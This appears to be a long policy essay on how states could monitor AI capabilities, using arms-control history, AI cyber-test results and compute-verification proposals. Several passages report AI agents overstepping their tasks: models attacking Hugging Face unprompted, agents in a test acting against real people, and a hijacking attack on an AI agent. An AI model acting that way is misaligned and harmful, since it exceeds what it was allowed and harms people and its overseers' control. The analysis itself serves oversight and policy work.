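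Inspections that find nothing reassure only people who think inspectors would probably have found any weapons that existed. Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons, and thinks that inspectors would miss them 80 per cent of the time. In 100 such cases, Iraq would have weapons in 90, and inspectors would find nothing in 72 of those. They would also find nothing in the other 10. After months of inspections that found nothing, the official should therefore still be 72/82, or 88 per cent, sure, which is only two percentage points lower than before. If he thought that inspectors would miss the weapons only 20 per cent of the time, the same result would lower his estimate to 64 per cent.

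After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a large American-led search concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein told his American interrogator in 2004 that he had not made this clearer because he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about how the United States would react. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran during their war from 1980 to 1988, and uncertainty about whether it still had them gave it some protection at almost no expense.

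*Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* finds that, in a large class of models, states have the same incentive to keep each other guessing about their military capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. Iraq had two audiences and couldn't reassure one without emboldening the other. Saddam's explanation may be too simple, though. By late 2002 his government was publicly denying having any weapons and was letting inspectors in, and much of the remaining doubt came from missing records and the government's history of lying.

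It is also unclear whether better evidence would have stopped the invasion. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and by March 2003 the troops were in place. Nobody in Washington doubted that the United States would win, so the disagreement wasn't about the probability of victory (p). American leaders said they feared what Iraq might be able to do later. *When do power shifts lead to war* uses the invasion to illustrate how a powerful state may attack a weaker one without conclusive evidence, because it fears that a secret weapons programme will succeed before it can respond. The paper adds that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to be waged against a state that isn't arming.

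### What happened when agreed transparency lapsed

The United States and Russia exchanged information about their nuclear forces voluntarily and in far more detail, whereas Iraq accepted inspectors under threat of invasion. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, each told the other twice a year how many missiles, bombers and warheads it had deployed and where it based them. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. In September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. In 1960, by contrast, American agencies' estimates of Soviet missiles had differed from one another by a factor of four.

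Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, and the United States stopped sending its own data soon afterwards. The State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit of 1,550 warheads, although it didn't think Russia had gone far above it. Both countries could still observe silos and submarines by satellite, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The treaty expired in February 2026. The loss of data made American estimates less precise but has not led to war so far.

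In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, but Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. The same suspicion later delayed agreement on inspections for a nuclear test ban. The Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed such flights, became possible only as the Cold War ended. From 2002, its members, eventually 34 countries, made more than 1,500 unarmed flights over one another, and any member could obtain the photographs. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights and left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine.

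The end of Open Skies probably did not make the war easier to start, because commercial satellites photographed the Russian build-up in detail. Open Skies more likely ended when it did because relations were already so bad that neither government saw much value in the flights.

### From missiles to AI

Counting missiles is much easier than measuring AI. A missile needs a silo, a submarine or a large vehicle, and a treaty can define what counts as one. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power supply, which gives some idea of how much compute a country has but doesn't show which models run there or what they can do. Copying a model takes minutes and leaves nothing to see from above. The results of even a good test may soon be out of date, whereas an analyst who counted missile silos could expect most of them to be there the following year.

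Some of what an evaluator might learn about AI would also become useless once disclosed. Early and Gartzke contrast satellites with cyber espionage, where the target fixes the weakness as soon as it discovers the intrusion. Similarly, if a government revealed a way into a rival's network to prove its model's strength, the rival would close it, and both sides would then need a new estimate of p.

The United States and Russia shared the most information when they were least likely to fight, and stopped as their relations worsened. Comparing states that accept transparency with states that refuse it would therefore make transparency look more effective than it is. The satellite study is less affected by this selection bias, because nobody needs a rival's permission to photograph it from orbit. But testing a rival's unreleased models normally requires permission, so the strongest evidence for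 monitoring comes from a method that governments can't simply copy for AI.

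## What would be measured, and who would measure it?

A government has to know what its AI systems can do before it can show a rival. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that trusted ways of verifying claims about frontier AI could ease international tension, but a claim about a model's abilities is only worth verifying if somebody has measured them. So monitoring would start with each government testing the models its own companies build.

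### The stages of a domestic regime

The office in charge would begin with a list of the developers and models it covers. Lawmakers usually choose them by the compute used in training, because it is easy to count. California's law on frontier AI applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. As training methods improve, either threshold will miss a larger number of capable models every year. An office meant to reduce the risk of war could also add any model that does well on its tests, however little compute went into training it.

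The office would then need access to each company's strongest model, even if it is unreleased. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were unreleased. Testers also need a version without the safeguards that make a model refuse to help with an attack. They learn nothing about a model's ability when it refuses, and a government that used the model in a war would presumably turn the safeguards off.

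The tests that matter most for conflict include tests of cyber operations, which bear on p directly, since a side that can break into the other's networks may be able to blind its radars or stop its trains. Tests of long autonomous tasks show how much a model can do before a person has to step in. Tests of AI research matter because a model that can automate it may make its owner much stronger in a year, even if it doesn't do so today. IFP cites an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar time, five to seven days.

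The fourth kind, tests of knowledge about biological and chemical weapons, is harder to relate to p. Models now do better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. The United States and China can already kill millions of people with nuclear weapons. This knowledge would therefore probably do little to change which of them would win a war, but it could matter a great deal to an AI system that had no army.

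The office would also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. To track progress over time, AISI gives every model the same modest allowance of 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a piece of text, often a short word). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest cyber tasks on every attempt within this allowance, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. The office would need both kinds of test. A fixed allowance would let it compare this year's models with last year's, but to estimate p it would need to know what a model can do with the best tools and as many tokens as a determined state would use.

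Next, the office would record how many copies of the model the developer could run at once, and on how much compute. It would also have to repeat the tests often, because the results would soon be out of date. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and nearly six in a year. Two newer models have since exceeded this trend.

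Testing on fixed dates isn't enough, because a developer can improve a model a great deal without announcing a new one. The office could ask developers to run a short automatic test on each new internal version and report any jump in the score, so that its own testers could examine the model ahead of schedule.

The office would report to particular officials, such as the defence minister and the head of intelligence analysis. They would need to know what the model did, how often it succeeded, what each attempt cost and how hard the testers tried. Otherwise they may judge a model by its launch publicity.

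### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI has published detailed results for a test called "The Last Ones", which simulates an attack on a company's network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and experts built in weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another. The model starts with access to the network, explores it and tries to take it over completely. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A typical test gives a model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

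Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version that AISI tested a month later succeeded twice as often.

| Model | AISI's report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | April 2026 | No complete takeover; 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), earlier version | April 2026 | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
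| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | Complete takeover in 6 of 10 attempts |

Each version of Mythos Preview had ten attempts, so some of the difference between them may be luck. But the later version also completed a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

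Because the steps come in sequence, a small gain in reliability can greatly raise the final score. If we assume for simplicity that every step is equally hard, a model that gets through each step 96.3 per cent of the time will complete all 32 in about 30 per cent of attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). At 98.4 per cent per step, it will complete the attack in about 60 per cent of attempts. An official who saw only the scores for separate skills could easily miss an improvement that doubled the number of networks a model could take over.

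The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI also tested two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The better one, GLM-5.2, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. A full run cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. Results like these help a government judge how long it has before states without a leading developer can carry out the same attacks.

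The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run organisation because nobody defends the network and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI warned in April that tests without defences would soon fail to separate the best models from one another. It then spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger protection and no deliberate weaknesses.

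GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, took over Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2 December 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on the easier network a few months before, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the test to last much longer.

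When two models succeed every time, testers have to compare them by time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The test network had automatic protection but no human defenders. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI thinks better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.

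A thousand attacks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to $168,000, which would hardly hold back a large state, but computing capacity might. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so carrying out a thousand such attacks in parallel and finishing in 15.4 hours would require processing about 1.3 million tokens a second. If a monitoring office knew how many tokens a second a developer's data centres could process with the model, it could tell ministers roughly how many networks of this kind the developer could attack overnight.

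### Who could do the measuring?

The developer has the best access, with every version of the model, the computing power to test them and engineers who know how to get good results from them. But it also has a commercial interest in what the tests show. A company that sells to armed forces may want its model to look powerful, and one that fears regulation may want it to look harmless. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in its highest category of cyber capability, "Critical". Constantin reports that AISI thought its own results supported this rating, which gives officials more reason to believe it.

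Outside evaluators have less to gain from a particular answer, but companies decide what evaluators can see. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, along with a researcher from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators also need funding, and the companies they examine are an obvious source.

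Government institutes can combine technical skill with a public mandate. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found two previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its staff combined them with a way of hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). But OpenAI describes its agreements with CAISI and its UK counterpart as voluntary, and an institute that needs a company's goodwill may hesitate to annoy it. A government may also want its own country's companies to do well.

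Intelligence agencies know things that the others don't, such as how a rival protects its military networks and what the government's own hackers can already do without AI. Someone with this knowledge has to interpret the test results before they can affect an estimate of p. An agency might also build a practice network that resembles a real target. But if its testers find a new way into foreign networks, the agency will want to keep it for its own use. Its interests can also bias its estimates, as happened with the American estimates of Soviet missiles in 1960.

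A sensible arrangement might have developers run the frequent tests, a government institute repeat the important ones, and intelligence agencies work out what the results mean for a war. Britain already has part of this. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, belongs to GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The signatories promised to monitor what their systems could do and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI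 model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic will pay for the work and that it and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

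METR's arrangement with Anthropic looks stronger. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, except to user data, legal material and details of how the company designs its models. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish its analysis, though it can ask METR to black out information in a few predefined categories.

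Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to stationing examiners inside large banks, Elbadil reports in *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. But bank examiners work for the state and can report their findings to it confidentially. METR is a private organisation that will publish its analysis, so officials and rival governments alike may see little more than the public does.

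OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Many safety researchers thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

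Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but calls the access "nothing like employee level".

Staff may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

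Even with full access, these assessors would mostly be studying what AI systems are inclined to do, which is not the question that matters most between rival states. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of a particular kind. Transluce will check how well OpenAI tests whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. This work could be very useful for preventing a conflict between humans and AI systems, but a defence official would learn little from it about whether a new model had changed the balance of power with China.

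### Government institutes and the law

AISI comes closest to supplying capability information that security officials can use. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model, and with the safeguards off. The NCSC responded to the results by advising British organisations. According to Help Net Security, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, wrote that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own. He also told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. His advice concerned the defence of ordinary networks, so a military planner would have to do more work to estimate p from it.

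An institute's tests can also go wrong and leave a gap in the record. During an AISI cyber test, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and strengthened its security. It resumed most testing only around the beginning of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that relied on AISI alone would have had no new results from the paused tests in the meantime, even if models were improving quickly.

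CAISI tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and in July it and AISI jointly published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. CAISI's results are relevant to security, but IFP thinks it needs a budget of at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, or $200 million a year. IFP also wants the White House to set out which agency is responsible for what. Otherwise, several offices could receive a worrying result without any of them acting on it.

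Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent, either itself or by appointing independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission would use them to check whether a company was obeying the Act or to investigate serious risks within the EU. The Act deals with models offered on the European market, so the Commission may have no power to inspect a model that an American developer uses only internally. The Act also excludes AI that governments use purely for military purposes. The Commission could learn a lot about a model's abilities from its evaluations, but the Act doesn't provide for regular reports to defence ministries.

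The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed its most serious risks. Normally every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

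California's quarterly summaries are unusual because they cover internal models and arrive on a schedule. But the developers assess the risks themselves, and they can describe a risk without giving the test scores behind it. The summaries go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for earthquakes, floods and wildfires.

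## How could rival states monitor each other without giving away secrets?

US officials can't learn about China's models from the reports that American developers and testers produce, and p depends on both countries' strength. Governments can learn a good deal about a rival without its help, but to learn more they need the rival to let foreigners look closely at some of its most valuable technology.

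### What a state can learn alone

The simplest method is to test the models a rival has released. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download a model and test it in private. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 and found that they trailed American ones, most clearly in software engineering and cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

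A gap in months can be roughly converted into a gap in ability. If the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a four-month lead means handling tasks about 1.8 times as long, and a seven-month lead about 2.8 times as long.

These tests miss models that laboratories haven't released. If Chinese developers were privately using models three months ahead of their public ones, the real gap might be only one to four months. American developers hold models back too, so an outsider can't be sure whether the published estimate is too high or too low. Export controls could also limit which models foreign testers can get. Beijing has proposed such controls on Chinese AI tools that use sensitive training data and are capable of hacking, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through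 export curbs*. If the controls kept Chinese companies from publishing their strongest models, AISI and CAISI could test only the weaker ones.

Satellite images and electricity records give a rough idea of how much computing a data centre can do. An analyst can estimate the centre's power use from its cooling equipment and its connection to the grid. Suppose a site draws 140 megawatts. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers and cooling, so the site could hold about 100,000 of them. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in about 29 days. But the site would look the same from orbit whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. The analyst also has to know which chips are inside, because newer ones do more work with the same power.

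Records of chip sales help states monitor each other, but they are incomplete. Gulf News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. Records of sales to China also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries and those that China makes itself. Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

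American export controls may be making Chinese computing harder to measure. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If Chinese developers rely more on domestic chips instead, American analysts can learn less about China's computing from Nvidia's sales.

Scientific papers sometimes reveal how much compute a developer used, but the developer decides what to publish. Spies might learn more by stealing the weights of an unreleased model, which testers could then examine as they would any downloadable model. However, a government will usually keep such a theft secret, so the victim won't know that its rival's estimate of p has changed. Someone who can copy a model may also be able to sabotage it, so a government that discovers the theft is unlikely to feel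 reassured.

### Declaring and checking large training runs

The most detailed cooperative methods that researchers have worked out are for monitoring training. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. The agreement would be meant to give warning and would not cap what either country could build.

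Daley thinks both governments might want mutual monitoring if surprises are damaging and neither expects a small lead to last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to warn anyone.

National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records of how they used their chips. A technical office under joint control would compare these records with an inventory of chips and with other evidence. If something didn't match, the office could ask for access to the site. A real agreement would also need the help of other countries that host the chips.

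The inventory matters because it lets inspectors check a sample. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and is using 20,000 of them for an undeclared run. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding one of the 20,000. After 150 random picks, the chance of missing all of them is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. So inspectors could probably catch a large run by examining a tiny share of the chips, if the chips' records had not been falsified. But if the country had left the 20,000 chips off the inventory, having smuggled them in or made them itself, inspectors could check all the declared chips and find nothing.

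In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to make the records hard to falsify. While a model trains, the chips occasionally store a *hash* of its weights, a short string of characters calculated from them. Any change to the weights changes the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. An inspector later collects some of these hashes, and the developer supplies the saved weights, data and code that it says produced them. The inspector then repeats part of the training. If the result doesn't match the developer's account, the developer would need to explain the difference.

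Repeating a training run to check it requires the developer's data and code, which the developer wants to keep secret. The two countries would need a computer that both trusted to do the check and keep no copies. The United States and China have no such computer.

Another approach is *attestation*, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself. Nvidia already sells this as a security feature that lets a company renting a chip in someone else's data centre check that it is genuine and running approved software. For a treaty, the signed statement would also have to cover what the chip had been used for, and the key would have to stay secret from an owner with the resources of a state. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from some up-to-date server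 processors, which allowed them to sign false statements.

Inspectors would also have to work quickly. The 20,000 hidden chips, if they were H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in just under five months. A report after that would be too late, because the developer would already have the model and could copy it anywhere. Daley therefore wants checks to continue throughout training, with a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity. He also wants escalating penalties, such as tougher inspections or losing access to the other country's market.

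Some monitoring could start now, because large data centres are easy to find and governments could order their operators to hand over logs. Verifying those logs without learning a state's other secrets is difficult if that state is trying to cheat. Daley says it remains "conjecture" whether anyone can do this for frontier computing.

Engineers from rival states could test monitoring equipment together before diplomats have agreed on anything. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for a twenty-year project, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, perhaps unofficial at first. Laboratories, chip makers and government agencies would measure what each monitoring system detects, what secrets it reveals and how soon it raises the alarm.

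Even if all of this worked, inspectors would be checking compute, which Daley accepts is a warning sign and not a measure of capability. To bring their estimates of p together, the two governments would also have to exchange test results. The training records could help. If a developer reported test scores for its new model, a matching hash would show that it had tested the declared model and not a weaker one, but it wouldn't show how hard the developer had tried to get a good result.

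### The price of access

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors who see enough to be sure that a state is complying may also see enough to threaten its security. They find evidence of this in the Cold War, in great-power rivalry before the Second World War, and in Iraq after 1991. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

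The bargaining model gives an idea of what a state could lose by admitting inspectors. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize. B can expect 0.40 of the prize from fighting, so it can insist on at least that much in a settlement. If A's inspectors visit B's data centres and notice a weakness that raises A's chance of winning to 60 per cent, B can expect only 0.32 from a war, and A can demand more in every future negotiation. The visit might not make war more likely, since both sides could still agree on A's chance of winning. But B would be worse off, so refusing the visit would have been sensible unless B expected the monitoring agreement to be worth more than the 0.08 it stood to lose.

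Some weapons are easier than others to monitor without exposing secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare ballistic missiles in silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so a rival can count silos from a distance. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector has to find out which by entering a building that may contain commercial secrets. This is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspectorate. Governments also disagreed about export controls and about protecting their biodefence research.

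Daley places AI between the two. A large cluster of chips is as hard to hide as a factory, but the same cluster may both train a commercial chatbot and analyse intelligence. To confirm that a training run had stayed below the threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips the site had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were working on. The answers would also show how quickly the country could assemble computing power in an emergency, which sites did military work and where the bottlenecks were. This is some of the information a military planner would most want when estimating p and choosing targets.

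### When better analysis makes agreement harder

Satellites and automated analysis can replace some visits, but Daley points out that the same tools help a rival extract more secrets from whatever a state does hand over. A series of simple reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and data on power consumption, those reports might show when its next model was due. A rival can also store the data and analyse it again in five years with much better AI, so a state has to consider what its reports might reveal later.

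He expects this to produce a vicious circle. A state that fears what its rival might infer will provide less data. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the state more afraid of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore leave the two governments with fewer agreements that both would accept.

Daley gives no example of the whole circle occurring, and the New START treaty suggests that it isn't inevitable. The treaty's inspections and data exchanges continued for years as satellites and software improved, and they ended for other reasons. But missiles are easy to count, and the United States and Russia had decades of practice. Daley's argument is probably stronger for data centres, where permitted and prohibited activity can take place on the same chips.

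He calls his remedy *filterability*. The equipment should separate the answer inspectors need from everything else, so that secrecy doesn't depend only on their promise to ignore the rest. The inspected state should also be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept.

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead could measure its radiation, but the measurements would reveal the warhead's design. Scientists have therefore built prototypes of a device called an information barrier, which takes the measurements, keeps them inside a sealed box and shows the inspector only a green or a red light.

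A similar device for AI might report only whether a training run had passed the agreed limit. But even one-word answers can reveal a lot if the inspector may ask many questions. Suppose a run used somewhere between zero and 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who can choose the limit each time can first ask whether the run used more than half of that maximum, then halve the remaining range with each further question. After ten answers, the inspector knows the total to within about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the original range. Fixing the limit in advance prevents this, but the timing of the answers can still reveal how much computing power the developer has. If a run starts on 1 March and the light turns red on 30 March, the inspector can work out that the developer has the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s.

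Daley wants engineers to test for this kind of leakage, including what an inspector could learn by asking repeatedly or by combining the answers with other data. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure in which researchers measured how much information leaked in six limited verification tasks and found ways to reduce it. The results are encouraging, but a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state would be far harder to protect. Filters also can't control what a rival's intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

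### Three inspections or seven

Some doubt will always remain, so governments have to decide how much they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the Americans asked for seven.

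Suppose 30 tremors a year were impossible to identify from a distance, and inspectors chose among them at random. The number 30 is invented, but the pattern would be similar with other numbers.

| Secret tests in a year | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 inspections find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 23% |
| 5 | 43% | 76% |
| 10 | 72% | 96% |

If a single secret test would be dangerous, neither number of inspections is enough. If a state would need ten tests to gain an advantage, three inspections might be enough to deter it, because it would face a 72 per cent chance of discovery. A seismologist could fill in the table, but couldn't say how many secret tests would matter or how much risk of discovery would deter Moscow. Daley describes both governments' numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

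Science still limited what either side could reasonably claim. The United States had earlier asked for about 20 inspections a year, but reduced that number partly because seismology had improved. Opponents of a ban could nevertheless point to real doubts about detection. For example, setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the shock. Opponents stressed how small the signal could be in the best conditions for hiding a test, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret. The treaty that the two countries signed later in 1963 did not ban underground tests, so it needed no inspections.

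Negotiators would likewise have to decide how large a hidden AI training run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Someone who wanted to block an agreement could always describe another way to cheat. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides test these possibilities and publish its conclusions, including how uncertain they are, but keep the details of how to cheat confidential. That might make it harder to raise a new technical objection whenever a deal was close, but only if both sides accepted the panel's judgement.

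### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are far from negotiating this kind of monitoring. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a first round of talks on AI, which ended without an agreement. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

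The current talks are part of the trade negotiations. The US and China held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led it. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

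Neither announcement defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He also thinks the channel's survival in a tense period would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

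The channel could help prevent a war that neither side wanted. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company on their own initiative, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Washington could call to explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But a government that had ordered one would say the same. Evidence such as the agents' logs would make the call more convincing, but the logs might reveal how the model worked. In any case, each government would learn about the other's accidents but very little about its strength.

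An exchange of testing methods would come closer to capability monitoring. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do this without revealing secrets by having testers in both countries examine the same open-weight model, which both already have, and compare their results. If one team got much stronger performance from the model than the other, they would learn that their methods differed before either had to interpret the other's scores in a crisis. But Bessent didn't promise to share test results.

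Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control, but didn't mention limits on military systems. Neither government has published rules or a way of checking them. It is hard to see how they could check human involvement, since an inspector watching an officer approve an attack couldn't tell whether the officer had considered the decision or just pressed the button.

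Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after he returned, but didn't say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports. When a journalist had asked him in Shenzhen what minimal safeguards might mean, he replied that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

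The two governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that people close to the Chinese negotiators had expected the round to cover how to classify AI risks, as well as which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail. The expected agenda didn't include declaring training runs, counting chips or exchanging test scores. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

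## How does a test result become an estimate of power?

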